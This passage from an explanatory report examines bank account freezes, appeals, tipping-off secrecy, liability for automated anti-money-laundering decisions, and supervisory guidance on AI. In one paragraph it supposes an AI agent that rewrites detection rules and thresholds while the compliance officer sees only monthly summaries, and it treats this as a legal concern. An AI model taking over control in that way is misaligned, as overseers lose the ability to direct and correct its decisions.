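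Excessive suspicion can reinforce itself in the same way. If analysts are too quick to report people who send money to a particular country, those reports go into the training data as successes. The model then flags more such customers, analysts report some of them, and each report becomes a reason for closer scrutiny next time.

The remedy is to collect some decisions that do not depend on the old ones. The bank can send a random sample of cases to two experienced investigators, who work separately and cannot see the score or the earlier decision. It can then use their answers to train and test the model. It should treat automatic closures that nobody has checked as unknown, not innocent. When a customer wins an appeal, the bank should correct the training data as well as the account, or the next model will learn to freeze the accounts of similar customers.

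### Complaints about closed accounts

British banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, ten times as many as in 2016–17, according to *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026). The figure comes from a freedom of information request, and in most cases the banks cited financial crime. Some of the accounts did belong to criminals, but the total does not show how many.

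Customers who disagree can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* reports that the ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about closures and restrictions in 2023–24 and upheld roughly 1,100, or 36 per cent of those it resolved. Banks closed about 408,000 accounts that year, so there was about one complaint for every 106 closures.

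Neither number is an error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, which pushes up the 36 per cent. Many wrongly treated customers open an account elsewhere instead of complaining, so 1,100 is probably far below the true number of mistakes. More recent figures cover a broader range of complaints. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, the ombudsman received 32,900 complaints about current accounts on all subjects in 2025/26, and it upheld 30 per cent of complaints about all products.

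Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reports that more than 20,000 consumers in the US had recently lost their accounts abruptly. Experts attributed this to the banks' response to federal immigration policy. A bank that treated such closures as false positives would try to fix its crime models when the cause was a decision by its managers.

An innocent customer can also lose a complaint if the firm acted properly. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6120698*, the payment firm Wise restricted a woman's account in June 2025, and her salary bounced. The ombudsman awarded nothing for this because Wise was following its legal duties. Wise later received a restraint order, so its concern may have been well founded, but the ombudsman was judging the firm's conduct, not her guilt. Upheld complaints therefore measure how often banks behaved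 badly, not how often they suspected the wrong person.

Firms are sometimes made to reverse their decisions. In late 2025 an ombudsman ordered Santander to remove a man's marker from Cifas, a fraud database that British firms share, and to pay him £200 (Rippengale, 2025, *DRN-5946650*). The marker had caused him difficulty when he remortgaged. Because other firms could see the marker, its removal was probably worth much more to him than the money.

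### What a working appeal needs

People need notice of a decision before they can appeal it. For accounts opened since 28 April 2026, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require British banks to give 90 days' notice of closure instead of two months. The notice must explain how to complain and give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. Customers with older accounts do not get these rights. The expected cost to firms is modest. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) estimates it at £76.1 million over ten years, or about £17 for each closed account if closures continue at the 2025 rate.

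But a bank does not have to send the notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with serious crime. An earlier draft required a reasonable belief, and the Treasury lowered the test after firms objected that it would be too hard to meet. Since banks cite financial crime for most closures, the exception could cover many of the people who most need an explanation. They can still complain, but they may not be told why the bank closed their account.

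A bank's reasons are useful when they identify something the customer can answer. A caterer who is told "Your account falls outside our risk appetite" doesn't know what to explain. If the bank asks her about three cash deposits on three Mondays, she can send the invoices for the weddings she catered.

She also needs money to live on while she waits. A British bank that lets a customer move criminal property risks committing an offence itself, but according to Financial Institutions News, it can now let customers use the part of their assets that it does not suspect. If it suspects £4,000 of a £20,000 balance, it can hold back the £4,000 and release the rest. Since 31 July 2025 it has also been able to process ordinary account transactions involving less than £3,000 of suspect property without first asking the authorities. These rules allow access but do not guarantee it. In the Financial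 Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4863163*, a couple whose joint account HSBC blocked in 2023 said they were told they could use only their salary or benefits. This at least covers food and rent, and a bank could apply it automatically as soon as it freezes an account.

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the first decision and has the power to reverse it. They should form a view from the evidence before reading the original conclusion, just as analysts should judge a case before seeing its score. A reviewer who has only the file behind the freeze decision will probably reach the same result, so somebody has to speak to the customer and look at what the customer sends.

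Deadlines should reflect how fast the harm grows. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA letter to House of Commons Treasury Committee on frozen bank accounts* (2021) reports that the FCA expects banks to investigate freezes within a reasonable time and not to deny people their money unnecessarily. This gives banks a lot of latitude. HSBC restricted one customer's account on 9 December 2025 and wrote to her on 13 March, 94 days later, to say it was closing the account. An adjudicator at the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman recommended rejecting her complaint.

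According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*, British firms have 15 days to answer a complaint about a freeze. They have eight weeks to answer one about a closure. The ombudsman then took more than three months to resolve just over half of all its cases in 2025/26. It can order the bank to cover losses or reopen the account, according to its *Bank account closures*, but someone who cannot pay this month's rent needs an answer from the bank within a day or two.

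Without a workable appeal, the customer may have to sue. Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, says that Bank of America almost ruined his business by closing his account with about $50,000 in it. Place (2026) reported in *Frozen or stolen?* that Horn was still trying to get the money back 18 months later. He also wants his lawsuit to win protections for other customers, which an ordinary complaint seldom does. An appeal also cannot help customers who give up before reaching a person, as many of Bank of America's benefit customers must have done after hours on the phone.

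When an appeal succeeds, the bank should find the fault behind the error and correct the other cases it affected, whether or not those customers complained. If the software confused two people with the same name, the bank can release the account and check whether the software made the same mistake with other customers. If a fraud indicator was faulty, some of the other customers it flagged may still be guilty, so investigators need to review each case again before releasing the money. In both situations, the bank has to correct any warning it passed to other firms, or those firms will go on refusing the customer.

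### What secrecy takes away

The ban on tipping off customers limits the notice and reasons a bank can give them, though less than many banks seem to assume. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued in September with four other agencies, lets banks ask customers about their transactions. Banks can also discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the suspect transactions, even if an informed customer might guess from them that the bank had filed a report.

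The agencies give good reasons for the secrecy. Disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and put the people who file reports in danger. But the statement permits banks to explain themselves without requiring them to, and a cautious bank may still prefer to send a vague letter.

If a bank sends detailed reasons to every restricted customer except those it has reported, a customer who receives a vague reply without reasons can infer that they have been reported. It is safer to give both groups the same kind of factual explanation. The staff who speak to customers can work from a list of transactions and questions without knowing whether a report exists, while the reviewer sees the whole file.

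An outside reviewer can also test evidence that the customer cannot see. The British ombudsman may ask a bank what its concerns were, how far it investigated and whether it contacted the police. This is a reasonable substitute for full disclosure, but a limited one, because customers cannot correct the bank's misreading of a payment if they don't know that the payment raised concerns.

None of this gives a wrongly reported customer a way to challenge the report itself. The EU's new right to an explanation and a challenge, in Article 76(5), does not cover reports either. The OCC requires banks to check automatic reports for missing information, which would not necessarily identify an innocent customer. A bank should therefore review a sample of the reports it has filed to see whether the suspicion was justified. When an appeal clears someone, the bank should also check whether it reported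 them and, if so, send the authorities the evidence that led it to clear them. The caterer cannot ask the bank to do this and will not be told if it does.

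## Who answers for a wrong decision

When a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account or closes an alert that would have exposed a money launderer, the law nearly always holds the bank responsible, whether an analyst or a program made the mistake. The choice between human and automated decisions matters much more to the people inside the bank, because it affects which of them has to explain the decision to a regulator or a court.

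### From the board to the vendor

The board is at the top of the chain of responsibility. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would require the board, an equivalent body or suitable senior managers to approve a firm's written anti-laundering programme. FinCEN asks whether they should approve only the overall design or also "parameter-level settings", which would include the score below which software closes an alert. It also asks whether to drop the approval requirement altogether. A board that approves only the overall design may never learn that someone has raised that cut-off and doubled the number of alerts closed without human review.

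The compliance officer runs the programme day to day. FinCEN expects this person to have the authority to make decisions about it, adequate staff and technology, and not too many other duties. Many banks also give each model an owner, who answers for how well it works. The reviewer has the least power of these people but is often the only one named on the customer's file.

The software vendor usually has no reporting duty for the bank's customers. The bank can sue the vendor if the product fails, but software contracts commonly limit damages to roughly the fees paid. A bank that pays $2 million a year for a monitoring system might recover $2 million towards a $100 million penalty. In Michigan, claimants sued companies that had worked on the benefit fraud system, but the state paid the $20 million settlement. The SCHUFA ruling gives some European score vendors duties towards the people they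 score, but the bank keeps its own duties.

Insurance may not fill the gap. According to a Gallagher Re and MIT report cited in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, standard policies leave significant gaps in cover, and American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The growth rate is so high partly because there can have been very few such lawsuits in 2021.

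Within the bank, the practical burden probably falls roughly like this:

| Design | Who has to explain the mistake first | Who can more easily avoid blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The reviewer who approved the decision | The managers who set the reviewer's caseload |
| Human-on-the-loop | The person watching, who may have had seconds to step in | The managers who decided how much one person should watch |
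| Human-out-of-the-loop | The managers who approved the system | Anyone who can blame the software |

Under English criminal law, an analyst who clears an alert despite reasonable grounds for suspicion could commit the offence of failing to report, which carries up to five years in prison. If software closes the same alert without human review, the bank may still have broken its own duties, but there is no analyst to prosecute. Employees can protect themselves by passing the case to the bank's reporting officer, so an analyst who fears prosecution has good reason to escalate almost everything.

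### Persons in the United States

Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, the duty to establish, maintain and enforce an anti-money-laundering programme must "remain the responsibility of, and be performed by, persons in the United States". According to FinCEN, those persons must also be accessible to, and supervised by, the Treasury and the relevant federal regulator. Because software is not a person, a fully automated programme would, at first reading, appear to break the law.

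But the duty is to run a programme, not to decide each case. When Congress passed the Act, banks' software had long decided by itself which payments did not need an alert, and nothing in the provision suggests that Congress wanted to stop this. Federal statutes also normally count a company as a person, so a bank could argue that it performs the duty itself, using software as its tool.

FinCEN treats the provision mainly as a rule about location. Its proposal would require the compliance officer to be in the United States but let staff abroad do some of the work. If the law allows an analyst in another country to review alerts for an American officer, it is hard to see why it would forbid using software in the United States to do the same.

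The rule would have more effect on an AI agent that managed the programme. Suppose an agent rewrites the detection rules, moves the thresholds and decides which customers need closer checks, while the officer receives a monthly summary. The agent would then do much of the work of maintaining the programme, and the officer would no longer have the decision-making role that FinCEN describes. On the most plausible reading, a bank may automate individual decisions but must leave people in charge of the rules for making them. The statute does not specify how much of that work an agent may do before the officer's role becomes nominal, and the courts do not appear to have decided the point.

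American rules generally prohibit sharing SARs with staff outside the country, with limited exceptions such as a bank's foreign head office. A bank whose vendor has engineers abroad would therefore have to prevent those engineers from opening the drafts its agent writes.

### Haider, LaFontaine and the capped alerts

Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, until 2008. Fraudsters had been tricking people into sending money through MoneyGram outlets, some of which helped the fraudsters. FinCEN fined Haider $1 million in 2014, and the government sued to collect it. Haider argued that only the company had a duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme. In January 2016 a federal judge in Minnesota rejected this argument because the law's penalty provision covers officers and employees as well as institutions.

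The ruling established that an individual could be liable, but Haider settled in 2017 before the court decided whether he was. He agreed to pay $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. He also accepted responsibility for failing to cut off outlets despite strong signs that they were complicit. The analysts who filed MoneyGram's SARs were the humans in the loop, but they generally did not see the evidence they most needed, the fraud department's figures on complaints about each outlet. Haider admitted that he had set up the programme this way.

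FinCEN's next case of this kind concerned a failure of automated monitoring at U.S. Bank. For several years until 2014, the bank capped the number of alerts its software produced according to how many its staff could handle. In its own tests of activity below the alert cut-offs, it kept finding transactions it should have reported, but it stopped the tests in 2012. When it later re-examined six months of transactions with better settings, it found 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. About 9 per cent of the extra alerts led to a report, compared with Fruth's estimate of 2 per cent for alerts in general, so the cap had hidden alerts that were more useful than average.

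U.S. Bank paid $613 million in 2018 to settle with prosecutors and regulators over its monitoring software, which capped the number of alerts sent to analysts. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. His subordinates had warned him that the caps were a problem, and the OCC had warned the bank. The analysts were not to blame, because they never saw the alerts that the caps suppressed.

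A few months later, the same bank was carrying out the benefit card freezes that the CFPB later objected to. There is no evidence that the earlier penalty caused the freezes. But a bank that has just paid $613 million for missing crime will almost certainly notice that wrongly blocking legitimate customers has cost less.

FinCEN's proposal to reserve serious action for "significant or systemic" failures might have made little difference to either MoneyGram or U.S. Bank. It covers only banks, so MoneyGram would not have benefited. The caps at U.S. Bank lasted for years and affected thousands of alerts, so they seem systemic. The proposal also leaves criminal liability unchanged.

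### The British senior managers regime

Since 2016, British banks have had to make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business, including the defences against financial crime. The money laundering reporting officer is one of the managers whom regulators must approve. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament dropped an earlier version that would have made managers prove they had taken such steps.

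Carlos Abarca's case shows how this can apply to a vendor's software. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not making sure the supplier was ready to run the platform. The case did not involve money laundering, but a manager who buys an AI agent to close alerts would be in much the same position. A vendor's assurance that the agent is accurate would probably not count as a reasonable step unless the bank had tested the agent.

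The regime doesn't ensure that an individual is held responsible whenever monitoring fails. Metro Bank automated its transaction monitoring in June 2016, but because of a fault in the data feed, the system missed payments made on the day a customer opened an account, and any later payments until the bank updated the account record. As a result, the bank failed to properly monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion. Fraudsters often use new accounts, which made the gap risky. Junior staff raised concerns in 2017 and 2018, but the bank did not find and fix the fault then. It introduced a fix in 2019, but until December 2020 it had no way to check that all the relevant payments were reaching the system. The FCA fined the bank £16.7 million in 2024.

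A human reviewer would not have helped at Metro Bank or U.S. Bank, because the software failed to raise the alerts that a reviewer would have read. The people who choose the data, the thresholds and the size of the team are therefore mainly responsible for missed crime.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 article that people who operate automated systems can become "moral crumple zones". They take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, although years of reliable automation had left them with little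 practice in flying by hand in such conditions.

A bank can blame the human-in-the-loop reviewer for a wrong decision that the bank's own choices made more likely. For example, it can give an analyst 200 alerts a day and a score that is usually right, then treat a missed launderer as the analyst's personal failure, even though it knows that automation bias is likely under these conditions.

The best-known financial crime cases fit the argument less well than one might expect. Haider and LaFontaine were senior people with real power over the systems that failed. In Michigan, people put much of the blame on the software. They still describe the case as a computer wrongly accusing thousands of claimants of fraud, which leaves out the officials who approved its rules. So blaming software can also protect managers, sometimes better than blaming a junior employee does.

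Britain's Post Office scandal is a much closer match. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices of offences such as theft and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system with faults that could show money missing when none was. The Post Office held branch managers responsible for shortfalls reported by software they could not inspect. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions that still stood. The people convicted used an accounting system rather than reviewing alerts, but they were in the position Elish describes, formally responsible for a result without control over how the system reached it.

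Public cases probably also understate how often banks blame analysts. Regulators pursue senior people, but a bank can blame an analyst in a performance review or by ending a contract, without leaving a public record. Elish's argument could therefore apply to everyday compliance work even if it rarely applies to court cases.

Defenders of named responsibility can reply that people take more care when they know they will answer for the result. If everyone at U.S. Bank could have called the caps a collective decision, the next executive to receive such a warning would have less reason to act on it. This is a strong argument for naming the managers who control a system, but a weaker one for naming reviewers, because the threat of punishment cannot give reviewers more time or better evidence.

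Personal liability also encourages compliance staff to guard against missed crime more than against wrongly suspecting customers. Haider and LaFontaine paid penalties over crime that their firms missed, and there is no comparable American case of a compliance officer paying a penalty for reports on innocent customers. In the earlier payment-block example, closing a case and acting on it have the same expected cost when the probability of crime is about 17 per cent. If fear of a personal penalty makes the reviewer treat a missed case as costing $30,000 instead of $10,000, that point falls to about 6 per cent (2,000/32,000). The reviewer would then block more honest customers' payments to protect themselves.

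The British test of reasonable steps answers part of Elish's objection because it depends on what someone in that position could have done. A bank could apply the same test to its own staff. If an analyst had only two minutes for a file that needed twenty and cleared a launderer, the bank should first question whoever set that limit.

### What supervisors now expect

FinCEN's proposal criticised the guidance on models as burdensome. A week after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the banking regulators replaced that guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering controls. The new joint guidance, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), recommends that banks name the people responsible for each stage of a model's life, keep an inventory of their models, document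 them, and test them before and after they are put into use. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise and independence to criticise a model and enough standing to get it changed.

Banks remain responsible for models they buy. A vendor may refuse to disclose its code or data, but under the guidance the bank should still understand how the model works and compare its results with actual outcomes.

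The guidance covers little of the software in this field. It applies to statistical models, including conventional machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and a simple test for deposits between $9,500 and $9,999 is probably one. A bank could detect structuring with such a rule, rank the alerts with a statistical model and have an agent write the reports, and the guidance would apply only to the ranking.

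Even there, failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. American Banker's article criticizes it for leaving bankers to work out for themselves how to handle AI agents.

Supervisors have since begun to address the omission. By June, examiners had started asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

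The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm and where the bank has given the system more power to act. The sophistication of the technology matters less. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents for staff. By the same reasoning, a crude filter that freezes accounts needs closer control than an agent that prepares a case for an investigator.

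According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, and write down what the system is allowed to do and when a person must review it. In a human-on-the-loop design, the person watching should have both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. Including practical ability is useful because someone watching 500 automatic payment decisions a minute has the authority to intervene but cannot do so in practice.

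The OCC's framework creates no enforceable requirements, and almost everything in it is something a bank "may" or "could" do. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically follow such guidance closely anyway. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The OCC's statement does not name that person, which is reasonable for an agency that answers for its documents as an institution. But a bank that kept no better record of who had approved an account freeze would struggle to explain the decision.

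### A record that can answer questions

To find out why a decision went wrong, an investigator has to be able to reconstruct it. For the caterer's three deposits of $9,700, a good record would contain:

| Part of the record | What the bank keeps | What it can show later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The deposits, her profile and any invoices, as they stood that day | Whether the bank already had the innocent explanation |
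| Version and settings | The rule or model in use, its threshold and who approved the last change | Whether an update caused the error and affected other customers |
| Recommendation | The score, the proposed action and the evidence cited | Whether the software was wrong before anyone saw the case |
| Review | The reviewer's name, the time spent, the files opened and the reason given | Whether the reviewer had a real chance to disagree |
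| Override | Any change to the recommendation, and how the case turned out | Whether overrides tend to correct errors or add them |

Timestamps can be more revealing than signatures, as with the Michigan cases that the software closed seconds after an employee had opened them.

A bank needs a fuller record when it uses AI agents. A language model may answer differently the next time, so the bank cannot reconstruct a decision by running the case again. The bank has to save the original answer, the instructions the agent received and each search the agent made. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should stop the vendor from changing versions without notice and give the bank access to the logs after the contract ends.

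The October 2025 guidance does not require American banks to document decisions not to report. But software can save its inputs, version and result with almost no effort, so a bank has little reason to leave automatic closures unrecorded.

A record of the individual case can still make the reviewer look solely responsible, because it ends with the reviewer's decision. The bank should therefore also record who set the thresholds and caseloads, which test results they saw and what warnings they received. Staff at U.S. Bank and Metro Bank raised concerns years before the banks were penalized. Recording each warning with its recipient and a dated reply makes it much harder for a manager to claim later that nobody knew, and protects the junior employee who spoke up.
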